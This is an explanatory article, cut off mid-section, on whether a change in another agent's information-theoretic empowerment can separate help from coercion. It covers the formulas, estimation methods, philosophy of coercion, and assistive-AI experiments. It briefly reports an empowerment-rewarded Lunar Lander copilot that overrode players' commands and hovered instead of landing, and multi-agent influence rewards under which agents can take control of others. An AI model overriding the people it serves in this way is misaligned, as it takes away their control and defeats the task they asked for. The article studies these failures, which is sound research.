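# Change in the influenced agent's empowerment as a test of helping versus coercing

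## What is the test, and where does it come from?

In artificial intelligence research, empowerment measures how much an agent, which may be a person, a robot or a program, can determine what happens next through its actions. Empowerment is high when the agent can choose among many distinct futures, and zero when its actions make no difference. The measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of how much can be learned about one signal from another, and its unit is the bit.

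The test classifies agent A's influence on agent B as help if it raised B's empowerment and as coercion if it lowered B's empowerment. No single paper states the test in full. It is an interpretation of work that uses a person's empowerment as a goal for robots and software assistants and, more recently, treats the loss of empowerment as a measure of harm.

### Influence without a sign

Researchers who train groups of AI agents often want to measure how much one agent, A, affects another, B. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) does this by comparing two sets of probabilities for B's next action. The first is the set B gives after seeing what A did. The second is averaged over everything A might have done instead, which amounts to B's behaviour if B took no account of A. A's influence on B at that moment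 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another.

Suppose B has to choose between two roads and, with A's contribution averaged out, would take each with probability 0.5. Then A does something, and B now takes the left road with probability 0.9. The divergence is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. A may have told B that the bridge on the right-hand road is down, or threatened to break B's arm if B went right. The divergence is the same in both cases because it is calculated only from B's probabilities, which are the same in both.

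Jaques and colleagues wanted to get agents to coordinate, and were not trying to distinguish helping from coercing. They gave some agents a bonus reward for influencing others in two simulated apple-gathering games, where each agent can gain in the short run by acting in ways that leave the group worse off. Groups with the bonus collected more apples. In one run, an influencer began moving only when it was pursuing an apple, so its movements revealed apples outside a neighbour's field of view. This is help by most standards, but the researchers acknowledge that an agent might influence another "in a non-cooperative way".

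They argue that this worry disappears when influence travels only through messages. The listener can ignore a message, and since its only reward comes from the game, it will learn to react only to messages that carry useful information. They also found that agents whose behaviour responded more to messages tended to earn more reward. The argument doesn't seem to hold in general, because a credible threat is useful information too. B is better off knowing about A's plan to break B's arm, and B can ignore the warning in the same sense that the listener can ignore a message. The threat is objectionable because A put the arm at risk in the first place, and B's action probabilities don't show that.

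Later work on influence rewards still does not distinguish helping from coercing. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a bonus for the effect of one agent's action on another agent's next state, and remarks that an agent maximising its total reward can "take control of" the others. That may be fine for coordination, but empowerment looks more attractive for telling help from coercion, because a change in the influenced agent's empowerment can be positive or negative.

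### Counting doors

Suppose B is in a hall with four doors, each leading to a different room, and must walk through one of them. B can bring about four distinguishable outcomes, and the base-2 logarithm of four is 2, so B has 2 bits of empowerment. If A locks two of the doors, B has 1 bit. If A instead adds four doors to four new rooms, B has eight outcomes and 3 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of outcomes, so losing five hundred outcomes out of a thousand is the same loss, in bits, as losing two out of four.

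B's empowerment depends on how many different outcomes B can reach, so another door adds to it only if it leads to a new outcome. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) describe a similar scene in *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"), in which a robot operates four doors. One is too small for the person to get through, and two others lead to the same place, so opening all four empowers the person no more than opening the right two. Reliability also matters. If every door opened onto a random room, B's choice of door would not affect which room B reached, and B's empowerment would be zero.

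A box can lower or raise an agent's empowerment, depending on whether the agent can push it. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, one of two 2005 papers that introduced the measure, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv consider an agent that can step to any of four neighbouring cells on an open grid or stay where it is. In five steps it can reach 61 cells, which gives an empowerment of 5.93 bits. An immovable box nearby blocks some paths and lowers this to as little as 5.86 bits. A box the agent can push raises it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent now also decides where the box ends up. A pushable box adds nothing if the sensor reports only the agent's position, because empowerment in this original form counts only control that the agent can perceive.

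In the example of the two roads, B could take the right-hand road and arrive with both arms intact before the threat, but not after it. The advice took no option away, because the bridge was already down. This difference is the intuition behind the test. It is reasonable, but the threat does not necessarily reduce B's empowerment, because arriving with a broken arm is also a distinguishable outcome, and it may not have been available before.

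### Help, coercion, manipulation and deception

"Help" is the loosest of the four words. Bottazzi and Troquard, in *On Help and Interpersonal Control*, start from a social psychology definition of helping as giving aid or benefit to another person, whatever the motive. The philosopher Raimo Tuomela requires that the helper contribute to the other person's goal and that the other person accept the contribution. Bottazzi and Troquard drop the requirement of acceptance. They say that A helps B when B is trying to bring something about and A makes sure that it happens if B tries. They borrow the example of a father who watches his one-year-old learn to eat with a spoon, ready to put the food in the child's mouth whenever the spoon misses. The father is helping even when the spoon doesn't miss.

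So help can mean greater welfare, success at one's own goal, or more ability, and empowerment measures only the last. Sometimes all three increase together. Suppose the child's attempts succeed half the time. Alone, he has about 0.32 bits of control over whether he eats. With his father as a backup, he eats whenever he tries and only then, which gives him a full bit. He also eats more and gets what he wants more often. But help with a goal doesn't always increase ability. In an example from Du and colleagues, heavy objects block a person's way down a hallway, and a robot could either move the objects or carry the person past them. The person reaches the goal either way, but being carried leaves them passive.

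Coercion has a sharper definition. Kiener, in *Coercion*, an entry in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes it as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. Force includes pushing someone to the floor or imprisoning them. Threats work by attaching a penalty to refusal, as in "your money or your life". Kiener also reports the common view that threats restrict a person's freedom while offers extend it, which is about as close as the philosophical literature comes to the empowerment test. Calling a proposal a threat requires a comparison point against which the person would be worse off, which philosophers have called the baseline since Robert Nozick's 1969 essay on coercion. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* calls accounts that explain coercion by how the target's situation changes "coercee-focused". The empowerment test belongs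 to this family and measures the change in bits.

The test differs from many other accounts of coercion in two ways. First, according to Kiener, most theorists think there is no coercion unless the victim gives in. The test has no such condition because it concerns only what B can do. Second, the test counts outcomes without considering whether a threat is legitimate. On "moralised" accounts, only an illegitimate threat coerces, so a police officer who says "drop the gun or I will shoot" coerces nobody. Non-moralised accounts count both the officer and a robber as coercing, as does the test. The sign of the change in B's empowerment can therefore identify coercion, but judging whether that coercion is wrong requires something more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry observes that few people think coercion is always unjustified, given its part in restraining the violent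 and bringing up children.

From here on, "manipulation" means influence that bypasses or impairs a person's reasoning without force or threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Ethics of Manipulation* gives the example of Irving, who wants Tonya to do something other than what she plans. He might exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, or make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. Philosophers disagree about what unites such tactics. Some say they bypass reason, while others call them a kind of pressure or trickery, and a definition covering every non-rational influence would also include dressing up for a job interview. The entry's most important point for the test is a remark it quotes from the philosopher Joseph Raz, that manipulation, "unlike coercion, does not interfere with a person's options". If Raz is right, Irving's manipulation will leave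 Tonya's empowerment unchanged.

Deception is deliberately causing a false belief. The exact scope of this definition is open to dispute. A survey of definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2008) lists the question of whether keeping someone from a true belief also counts. Deception can also overlap with manipulation and coercion. Irving may lie to Tonya to manipulate her, and a robber who threatens someone with a toy gun both deceives and coerces them.

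### Four claims in one

The test sounds like a single statement, but it bundles four, and any of them can be false while the others hold.

1. A gain is help: whenever A raises B's empowerment, A has helped B.
2. Help is a gain: whenever A helps B, B's empowerment rises.
3. A loss is coercion: whenever A lowers B's empowerment, A has coerced B.
4. Coercion is a loss: whenever A coerces B, B's empowerment falls.

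Three of these claims already look doubtful. The person the robot carries down the hallway gets a kind of help but no obvious gain in ability, which counts against the second claim. The third claim looks too strong, because if A had carelessly left that immovable box on the grid, B would have lost up to 0.07 bits, and hardly anyone would call this coercion. The broken arm example casts doubt on the fourth. The first is harder to refute with small examples, but it would fail if someone could manipulate a person by widening their options.

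How much it matters if one of the claims is false depends on what the test is used for. An engineer who trains an assistant to raise its user's empowerment relies on the first claim. If only the second is false, the assistant will miss some kinds of help, which is unfortunate but probably not dangerous. An auditor who treats falls in users' empowerment as a sign of coercion needs the fourth claim to avoid missing coercion and the third to limit false alarms. Neither of them can use the test to classify influence that leaves empowerment unchanged, as manipulation does if Raz is right.

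### From an agent's own options to someone else's

Empowerment began as a theory of what an agent might want for itself. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv were looking for a goal that would suit any creature or robot in any setting, so that designers would not have to write a new one for each task. Their companion paper *Empowerment* lists the observations they worked from. Players of the board game Othello do better, other things being equal, when they keep more moves available. Money gives a person more opportunities, and high rank gives a chimpanzee more choice of mates. The researchers thought these cases all involved striving for situations with more options, and they summed up their advice to an agent as "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

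In its original form, empowerment counts only an agent's own options and does not measure whether the agent helps others. The chimpanzee's rank, for example, is something it holds over other chimpanzees, and an agent that maximised its own empowerment would have no reason to preserve theirs. The measure became morally interesting later, when researchers kept the formula but changed whose options it counts.

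The clearest early version of this test is in Salge and Polani's (2017) *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics*, which develops an idea that Salge and colleagues put forward in 2014. Isaac Asimov's fictional laws forbid a robot to injure a human or let one come to harm, and require it to obey orders and protect itself. Salge and Polani object that robots cannot reliably interpret a word like "harm", which people themselves argue about in court. They propose replacing the laws with three quantities. A robot that maintains its own empowerment will tend to preserve itself. A robot that maintains the human's empowerment will tend to keep the human safe and stay out of the way. The third quantity, the influence of the human's actions on what the robot senses, gives the robot a reason to stay within reach and respond predictably.

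The test derives from the second of these quantities. In one of Salge and Polani's simulations, a laser bars a person's path but does not harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot blocks the beam, clearing the way, and low when the robot stands close enough to block the person's movement. Both results come from counting where the person can go, without any description of lasers as dangerous or crowding as rude. Salge and Polani also conjecture that the other two quantities are stand-ins for the human's empowerment over a long enough period, since a robot that gets itself destroyed cannot protect anyone later.

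They say that the three quantities do not give a complete account of ethical behaviour for robots. They point out that laws often curtail freedom in the short run to prevent damage in the long run, which a robot that looks only a few steps ahead would miss. They also note that control over something two agents share is limited, so if one has full control, the other has none. A helper's gain can therefore be the other party's loss, and it matters a good deal whose empowerment the helper is maximising.

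Du and colleagues turned the idea into a training method for assistants in 2020 and tried it with human users. They argued that an assistant that raises a person's ability to act need not guess what the person wants. By late 2026 that feature had also come to look like a weakness. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) observe that empowerment leaves out a person's goals entirely, and they do not claim that it is a safe objective for an AI system by itself. They want a measure of power partly to track whether people are losing control to AI systems through many small, individually unremarkable transfers. A more basic difficulty is that the standard definition treats a single agent acting on its surroundings. As *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*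 (2026) points out, it does not extend directly to several agents that respond to one another, which is the only situation in which help or coercion can arise.

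## How is a change in another agent's empowerment measured?

Researchers who want to measure B's empowerment while A is also present usually treat A as part of B's surroundings. They work out how likely each outcome is for each thing B might do, averaging over what A is likely to do in the meantime, and then calculate B's empowerment as if A were the weather. A change is the difference between two such numbers:

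Δ = E(s₁ | π₁) − E(s₀ | π₀)

E is B's empowerment. The situation after A's influence is s₁, and π₁ is A's policy, the probability of each action A might take in each situation. The baseline situation and policy are s₀ and π₀. A can affect B's empowerment through either the situation or the policy. Locking a door and leaving changes the situation, while standing at the door and pushing B back is part of A's policy. Under the test, a positive Δ means help and a negative Δ means coercion. The result depends on how E is calculated, and there are three main methods in the literature.

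### Empowerment: the best possible spread of actions

Let X be a sequence of n actions by B, and Y the state of the world n steps later. In the original definition by Klyubin and colleagues, B's empowerment in situation s is

E(s) = max over p(x) of I(X; Y | s)

I(X; Y | s) = Σ p(x) p(y | x, s) log₂ [ p(y | x, s) / p(y | s) ]

Here p(x) is the probability that B performs the sequence x, p(y | x, s) is the probability that x leads from s to the outcome y, and p(y | s) is the probability of y averaged over all the sequences B might perform. The sum runs over all pairs of sequence and outcome. I is the mutual information, the average number of bits the outcome carries about what B did. "Max" means the highest value of I over all probability distributions on B's action sequences. Information theorists call this maximum the capacity of the channel from actions to outcomes.

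Mutual information also equals H(Y | s) − H(Y | X, s), where H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. The first term is the variety of B's outcomes, and the second is the part of that variety that comes from chance. In a deterministic world the second term is zero. Mutual information is then highest when B makes every reachable state equally likely, and empowerment reduces to the logarithm of the number of reachable states, as *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains.

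When B's actions sometimes fail, B's empowerment can fall by a larger percentage than the failure rate. Suppose B has a two-way switch that works 90% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. If B uses both settings equally often, the outcome has 1 bit of uncertainty, and 0.47 bits remain even when B's choice is known. B's empowerment is the difference, 0.53 bits. A fully reliable switch would give 1 bit, so a 10% failure rate reduces B's empowerment by nearly half. If the failures were recognisable, for example because the switch jammed instead of doing the opposite, B would keep 0.9 bits.

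B's empowerment is calculated using the spread of actions that maximises it, which may differ from what B will do. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes empowerment as a property of the state, the environment's dynamics and the available actions, not of the agent's policy. This suits the test in one respect, because a prisoner who would have stayed at home anyway has still lost the option of going out. But the measure also counts options that B would never think of using.

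The measure also depends on whether B can react along the way. In the original version, B commits to the whole sequence of actions in advance. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues let B respond to events and count the whole path instead of only its end point, which never gives a lower figure than the original. Their version seems more sensible for a person dealing with another agent.

### Effective empowerment: how B in fact behaves

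Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, drop the maximisation and calculate mutual information for the behaviour that A and B actually show. They call the result effective empowerment:

E_eff = average of Σ γᵗ I(Xₜ; S⁺ | Sₜ)

Sₜ is the state at step t, and Xₜ is the single action B takes there. S⁺ is a later state, a random number of steps ahead. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight and sets the typical distance to S⁺, about 1/(1 − γ) steps, or ten when γ is 0.9. The average is over the ways events can unfold under the two agents' policies. The reason for the change is that researchers can record how people behave, but have no samples of how people would behave if they spread their actions in the most informative way.

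The change has an awkward consequence. Take a deterministic world in which each of B's actions leads to a different and lasting outcome. Anyone who sees the outcome can then tell exactly what B did, so H(X | S⁺) is zero and

I(X; S⁺) = H(X) − H(X | S⁺) = H(X)

Effective empowerment at that step is the entropy of B's choices. Someone who drinks tea every morning has zero bits, no matter how many other drinks are available. If they tossed a coin to choose between tea and coffee, they would have one bit.

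In the example of the two roads, the advice and the threat both moved B from even odds to a 0.9 probability of going left. If the two roads lead to different outcomes, B's effective empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits. This loss of 0.53 bits equals the influence that the divergence measure gave earlier, because divergence from even odds equals lost entropy. A test based on effective empowerment would therefore classify both the honest advice and the threat as coercion. That looks close to disqualifying the test for cases where A influences B's decisions. It is less of a problem where A clears an obstacle and B's habits stay roughly the same, which is closer to the use that Myers and colleagues had in mind.

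### Goal-attainment power: what B could get if B wanted it

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, start from goals instead of actions. A goal g is a set of states in which something that B might want is true. For each goal they define a capability C(s, g), which equals

- 1 if the goal already holds in s,
- 0 if everything has ended without it,
- otherwise γ times the average of C(s′, g) over the possible next states s′.

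The average assumes that B is pursuing g, and that everyone else, A included, behaves as the model predicts. The discount γ again lies between 0 and 1. C is therefore the chance that B would reach the goal if B were trying to, marked down for delay. The effective number of attainable goals is the sum of the squared capabilities, and goal-attainment power is its logarithm:

N_eff(s) = Σ C(s, g)², summed over all goals g

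I_B(s) = log₂ N_eff(s)

If B can reach any one of k goals for certain, B has log₂ k bits of empowerment, the same as under the original measure. Squaring each goal's success probability gives less weight to unreliable goals. Two goals that B would reach half the time each add up to half an effective goal, while one certain goal counts as one.

The exponent could be any number above 1, and Heitzig and Potham give a symmetry argument for 2. Suppose there are k possible outcomes. If B decides which one occurs, B has log₂ k bits. If chance decides, every goal has probability 1/k whatever B does, and an exponent of 2 gives exactly minus log₂ k. They read this as B being powerless and nature all-powerful, the mirror image of the first case. It is a convention, though a tidy one. (In their full framework power never goes below zero, because they require the present state to satisfy at least one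 possible goal, which always counts as attained. The examples here leave that goal out.)

The measure needs a model of how people choose, because C depends on what B would do to pursue each goal, not on the best thing B could do. In the earlier example of a hall with four doors to four rooms, a sign on each door lets B go to whichever room B wants, and B has 2 bits by both measures. Without signs, B can still walk through any door, so empowerment in the original sense is still 2 bits. But B now finds the intended room only one time in four, so the effective number of attainable goals is 4 × 1/16 = 1/4, and goal-attainment power is −2 bits.

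To calculate this, someone has to decide whether B can read the signs or remembers the building from last week. Heitzig and Potham sketch a model that mixes habit with imperfectly rational choice and includes B's beliefs about what other people will do. The method is attractive because it doesn't require knowing B's actual goal, but it does require knowing how B would pursue goals that B may never have had, and records of B's behaviour contain little about that. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking" in the behaviour model, since an optimistic model overstates people's power. The list of goals is another weak point, because a goal listed in ten slightly different versions counts roughly ten times.

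The table gives all three measures, in bits, for one use of a two-way switch. The goals are the switch's two outcomes, and there is no discounting.

| Case | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Goal-attainment power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable switch, B uses both settings equally | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reliable switch, B always picks the same setting from habit | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Switch works 90% of the time, B uses both settings equally | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
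| Reliable switch without labels, so B guesses | 1 | 1 | −1 |

These cases are artificial, but the measures also disagree in ordinary random ones. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 environments of 50 situations each, with eight actions and five outcomes, and asked which situation in each environment was best for a person. Empowerment and the information that goal-directed behaviour actually generated gave the same best situation in 57.8% of environments. That information measure agreed with a score based on goal-attainment power, with an exponent of 1, in only 41.8%. The conditions favoured agreement, since every outcome was something the person might want.

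### Estimating the numbers

When the probabilities are known and the world is small, the usual tool is the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm, which Suguru Arimoto and Richard Blahut invented independently in 1972. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, set out the procedure for empowerment:

1. Give every action sequence the same probability.
2. For each sequence, calculate the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes it leads to and B's outcomes on average.
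3. Multiply the probability of each sequence by e raised to its divergence (in natural units, not bits), then rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities stop changing.

Suppose B has three buttons, one that turns a boat left and two that turn it right. If B presses each with equal probability, the boat goes left a third of the time, and the mutual information is 0.92 bits. The "left" button has the larger divergence because it leads to the rarer outcome. Step 3 multiplies its probability by 3 and that of each "right" button by 1.5, which after rescaling gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Both outcomes are now equally likely, the mutual information is 1 bit, and another round changes nothing. The second "right" button adds nothing to B's empowerment because it duplicates the first. *Parameter Estimation of Mutual Information Maximized Channels* (2026)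 notes that the stopping point satisfies the optimality conditions of a convex problem, so the algorithm cannot stop at a suboptimal answer.

The algorithm requires the probability of every outcome for every action sequence. These are hard to supply, since five actions over ten steps already make 9.8 million sequences. The probabilities also depend on a forecast of what A will do, and the algorithm will give a precise answer even if that forecast is bad.

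Simulation takes less computation. In their small grid world, Du and colleagues ran 1,000 random trajectories from the current situation, counted the distinct arrangements of person and blocks at the end, and took the logarithm. An estimate from 1,000 runs can never exceed 10 bits, so it misses any gain beyond that. It also misses places that random movement rarely reaches. If a room lies at the end of a corridor that takes ten correct moves in a row, with five actions to choose from, a random run finds it about once in 9.8 million attempts, though a person could walk there. When outcomes depend partly on chance, counting end states can instead overestimate empowerment. If each of four doors opens at random onto one of the same four rooms, the simulation finds four end states and gives 2 bits, but the true figure is zero because the choice of door has no effect.

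In continuous worlds, end states are almost never identical, so counting them is pointless. For their study with human users, Du and colleagues used the variance of the simulated end states instead. They say that this proxy assumes the same amount of noise everywhere and little of it relative to the effects of the actions. For a pendulum, it peaked in the upright position, as true empowerment does. But variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. Suppose B can end up at either end of a ten-metre corridor but nowhere in between. If all outcomes are equally likely, the variance is 25, and B's empowerment is 1 bit. A then opens nine stopping places between the ends, a metre apart. B now has eleven outcomes and 3.46 bits of empowerment, but the variance falls to 10, so the proxy would classify A's action as coercion.

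Myers and colleagues estimate effective empowerment with contrastive learning, which trains neural networks to tell real pairs from mismatched ones. They use three networks, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called a representation. The first takes the current state and both agents' actions, the second takes the same input without B's action, and the third takes a later state. Training raises the match between a current situation and the later states that followed it, and lowers the match with later states drawn from elsewhere in the data. The researchers then subtract the match computed without B's action from the match computed with it. The difference estimates log [ P(s⁺ | s, x) / P(s⁺ | s) ], which measures how much more likely B's action x made the later state s⁺. Averaging this over recorded behaviour gives the mutual information.

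This method works with images and needs no model of the world, but its estimate can be off by an additive constant. The constant doesn't affect which assistant scores highest, as Myers and colleagues point out, but it could well affect the test. If an auditor trained one set of networks on data with A present and another on data without A, the two constants might differ, and that difference could determine the sign of a small Δ. The method also learns little about actions that B seldom takes, and it requires a record of B's actions, which may be hard to observe.

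*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a shortcut for an assistant that suggests text to a human writer. Effective empowerment over a single action cannot exceed the entropy of that action, so the method estimates how unpredictable the person's next piece of text is, using a single sample and a pre-trained language model in place of the person. This estimates only an upper bound, which can fall while effective empowerment rises, so a change in the bound does not show whether effective empowerment rose or fell.

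### Choices that can reverse the sign

Even with perfect estimates, Δ depends on choices that the formulas leave open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) acknowledge in *Empowerment — an Introduction* that applying the measure involves several choices that can affect the result. Four of these matter most for a test that depends on the sign of Δ.

The horizon is the number of future steps the measure covers. Suppose B stands in the middle of a closed room of three by three cells, and A moves B into a long straight corridor. B can step to a neighbouring cell or stay put.

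| Steps ahead | Cells B can reach from the room | Cells B can reach from the corridor | Change in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 | −0.74 |
| 3 | 9 | 7 | −0.36 |
| 4 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| 10 | 9 | 21 | +1.22 |

The same move can count as coercion at a horizon of three steps and as help at ten. A short horizon can also miss fatal outcomes. Klyubin and colleagues suggest treating death as a state in which all actions have the same effect, so that empowerment drops to zero. But if A sends B down a path that is fatal at the fifth step, a four-step measure may show no loss. A very long horizon is not an obvious remedy, because the maximum possible empowerment grows in proportion to the number of steps, which gives more weight to influence over things nobody cares about.

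Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, study whether an assistant that serves one person reduces the empowerment of a bystander. At each step, they measure the bystander's empowerment over the next three steps, then add up these values over a 50-step episode. The sum includes late effects of the assistant's behaviour, but only once they affect what the bystander can do within three steps.

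A second choice is which states count as different. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a person with four possible goals and a robot that can leave one of two controls working. One control lets the person reach any of the goals. The other is a board of seven toggles that affect nothing the person might want. Over three steps, the goal control allows 13 distinct paths (one of four goals at one of three moments, or none at all), which is 3.70 bits. The board allows eight choices at each step, which gives 512 paths, or 9 bits. A robot that moves the person from the goal control to the board therefore adds 5.3 bits of empowerment. If states count as different only by which goal, if any, the person has reached, the same change reduces the distinguishable end states from five to one, a loss of 2.3 bits.

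Measuring a change in another agent's empowerment always requires a judgment about which differences in the world matter. In continuous worlds, this judgment can be implicit in a technical setting. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* describes adding noise to what the agent senses so that its empowerment stays finite, and the amount of noise determines which differences are too small to count. Yang and colleagues count only differences in the bystander's final position. In some of their layouts, a bystander needs a key to earn a reward, but losing access to the key would affect its measured empowerment only to the extent that it limited where the bystander could go.

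The measured change also depends on whether the state is what B perceives or the actual state of the world. Klyubin and colleagues used what the agent perceives, while Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use underlying states to capture an agent's "true influence". If A blindfolds B, B's empowerment over what B can see drops to zero under the first definition, but under the second it doesn't change as long as B can still do the same things.

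The third choice is whose behaviour to hold fixed, and how. Suppose B is in a passage with two exits, so B has 1 bit of empowerment. A moves B to a hall with four exits and then blocks whichever one B approaches. If the calculation uses A's real policy, B can't leave the hall, so its empowerment falls to 0. If the analyst doesn't know A's policy and assumes that A blocks an exit at random, B's attempts succeed three times in four. The calculation then gives 1.5 bits, and the move appears to help B.

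Something similar happens in published work by Yang and colleagues. They define a bystander's empowerment under the assistant's learned policy, but they estimate it by fixing the bystander's first action and then having every agent, including the assistant, move at random for the remaining steps. The learned policy therefore affects the estimate only through the situations it has already produced. The estimate can reflect that the assistant has already frozen the bystander in place, but not that the assistant is certain to do so as soon as the bystander moves.

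Randomising B's later steps also lowers its measured empowerment. Suppose an agent on an open line must step left or right three times. If it controls all three steps, it can reach four positions, which is 2 bits. If it controls only the first step and the other two are random, it has 0.31 bits. The same choice arises when learning from recorded data. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) contrasts the influence of single actions, as the recorded agent took them, with the influence of skills, which are whole ways of behaving. An obstacle that B can walk around in a few steps may greatly reduce the first measure but barely change the second.

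Finally, Δ needs a baseline. Philosophers of coercion often use a moral one, such as what A owes B, but at least three baselines require no moral judgement. Suppose B can reach eight villages in the morning, and a flood is coming that will cut off all but two. A builds a flood bank that keeps four of the eight reachable. B has gone from 3 bits to 2 since the morning, so A counts as coercing B if the baseline is B's earlier empowerment. But B would have had only 1 bit without A, so A counts as helping if the baseline is what would have happened without A.

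The second answer is clearly better here, but imagining A absent also has problems. If a neighbour would have built the same bank, A's work made no difference to B's empowerment, yet most people would still say that A helped. Someone also has to decide what A's absence includes. If A is B's employer, it isn't clear whether B's job disappears too.

Yang and colleagues use a third baseline, an assistant that acts at random. It is easy to simulate, and they call it "no assistance", but a random assistant can still affect the bystander. In one of their layouts, the bystander starts trapped in a corner behind a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box where it is. The bystander is as trapped as it would be with no assistant. However, a random assistant would sometimes have moved the box, so the trained one counts as having disempowered the bystander, which the researchers call disempowerment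 by omission. In another set of layouts, the assistant can freeze the bystander for three steps. A random assistant will sometimes do this, so if the bystander has no box to escape from, an assistant that does nothing could count as helping.

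## Does raising a person's empowerment help them?

In most experiments so far, raising an agent's empowerment has helped it achieve its goal. Since 2020, several groups have tested this by training an assistant to increase another agent's options without giving the assistant that agent's goal. But many of the agents being assisted were programs, not people, and a few assistants got in the way because they kept options open. The results bear mainly on the first of the four claims, that a gain in empowerment is help.

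### Clearing a path to an unknown goal

Du and colleagues began with a grid on which a simulated person heads straight for a goal square. Blocks stand in the way. The person can't move them, but an assistant can move a block to any free neighbouring square. The assistant observes the person and the blocks but not the goal. In one layout, two blocks shut the person into a corner, and in the other, four blocks surround the person in the centre of the grid. They ran 100 trials with random goals and counted a trial as a failure if the person had not reached the goal after 1,000 steps.

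The empowerment assistant was compared with one that inferred the person's goal by keeping a list of candidate goals and updating the probability of each as the person moved. The list contained either two squares or every square on the grid, and in some trials the two-square list left out the true goal. The table gives success rates, with the average number of steps in successful trials in brackets.

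| Assistant | Person in corner | Person in centre |
|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Goal inference, two candidates without the true goal | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.3) |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.8) |
| Empowerment, estimated from variance | 99% (8.79) | 100% (6.71) |
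| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% (4.1) | 100% (1.91) |

Goal inference failed when the assistant was wrong or unsure about the goal and put a block on top of it. The person walked up to the block and waited. Because the person had stopped moving, the assistant learned nothing more and left the block there. An empowerment assistant would move the block simply because it limits where the person can go.

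This is a real advantage, though the comparison overstates it a little. Walking up to a block and standing there is a strong hint that a better model of people would account for, and real people can also point. With a short, correct list of possible goals, goal inference was just as reliable and took little more than half as many steps in the centre layout. Du and colleagues recommend goal inference when the possible goals are few and known, and suggest combining the two methods.

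### The copilot that would not land

The second experiment used Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. Most people find it very hard. A software copilot receives the player's commands and can replace any command it rates far below the best alternative. The copilot isn't given the flags' location, so it must rely on the craft's motion and the player's last 20 inputs.

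Du and colleagues trained two versions of the assistant, both rewarded for successful landings. One also earned a bonus for empowerment, which the researchers estimated with their variance proxy from ten random continuations. The experiment therefore tests empowerment only as a supplement to an ordinary reward.

With simulated pilots, the bonus helped in most cases. A pilot that chose a wrong action 30% of the time landed 11.6% of its flights without a copilot, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the empowerment copilot. A pilot that tended to repeat its previous action did about equally well with either copilot (38.4% without the bonus and 37.3% with it).

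Twenty people then played 50 rounds with each copilot, after 25 practice rounds. The researchers balanced the order of the copilots to cancel out practice effects, and did not tell the players how the two differed. Players landed 17% of the time with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the empowerment copilot, a difference that chance would very rarely produce (p < 0.0001). The study compared the copilots only with each other, so some of the gain may come from removing a hindrance, since the ordinary copilot sometimes took over and flew away from the landing site.

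It is less clear that players felt more in control. On a seven-point scale, they rated their control over the lander at 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the ordinary one. Taken alone, this difference has a p-value of 0.025. But the survey had seven such questions, and each extra question makes it more likely that at least one will show a difference by chance. The Bonferroni correction allows for this by multiplying each p-value by the number of questions, which gives 0.175 here. Only one difference remained statistically significant after the correction: players agreed more strongly that the empowerment copilot made parts of the task easier. Their comments suggest that it steadied the craft but left them less control over the side thrusters. That is an awkward result for a method meant to give people control, but 20 players are too few to settle the matter.

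When the researchers gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. This happened partly because the variance bonus estimates empowerment from where the craft could go, regardless of who is flying it. If the copilot overrides every command, the player has no empowerment, but a steady craft still earns the bonus. A measure that took account of the copilot's policy would have avoided this mistake.

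A better measure would not solve the other part of the problem. A hovering craft can still go almost anywhere, while a landed craft has no moves left because the game is over. The player wants control in order to land, so a copilot that lands the craft safely helps the player even though it reduces the player's empowerment. This is further evidence against the claim that helping someone always increases their empowerment.

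### More choice for another agent

In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained helpers to increase the choices of another program, the "leader". They reasoned that a helper that doesn't know the leader's goal should give the leader access to many future states, because such access is useful for most goals. They cite a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best behaviour for most goals keeps more options open, but they acknowledge that this guarantees nothing about any particular goal.

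They measured the leader's choice in three ways:

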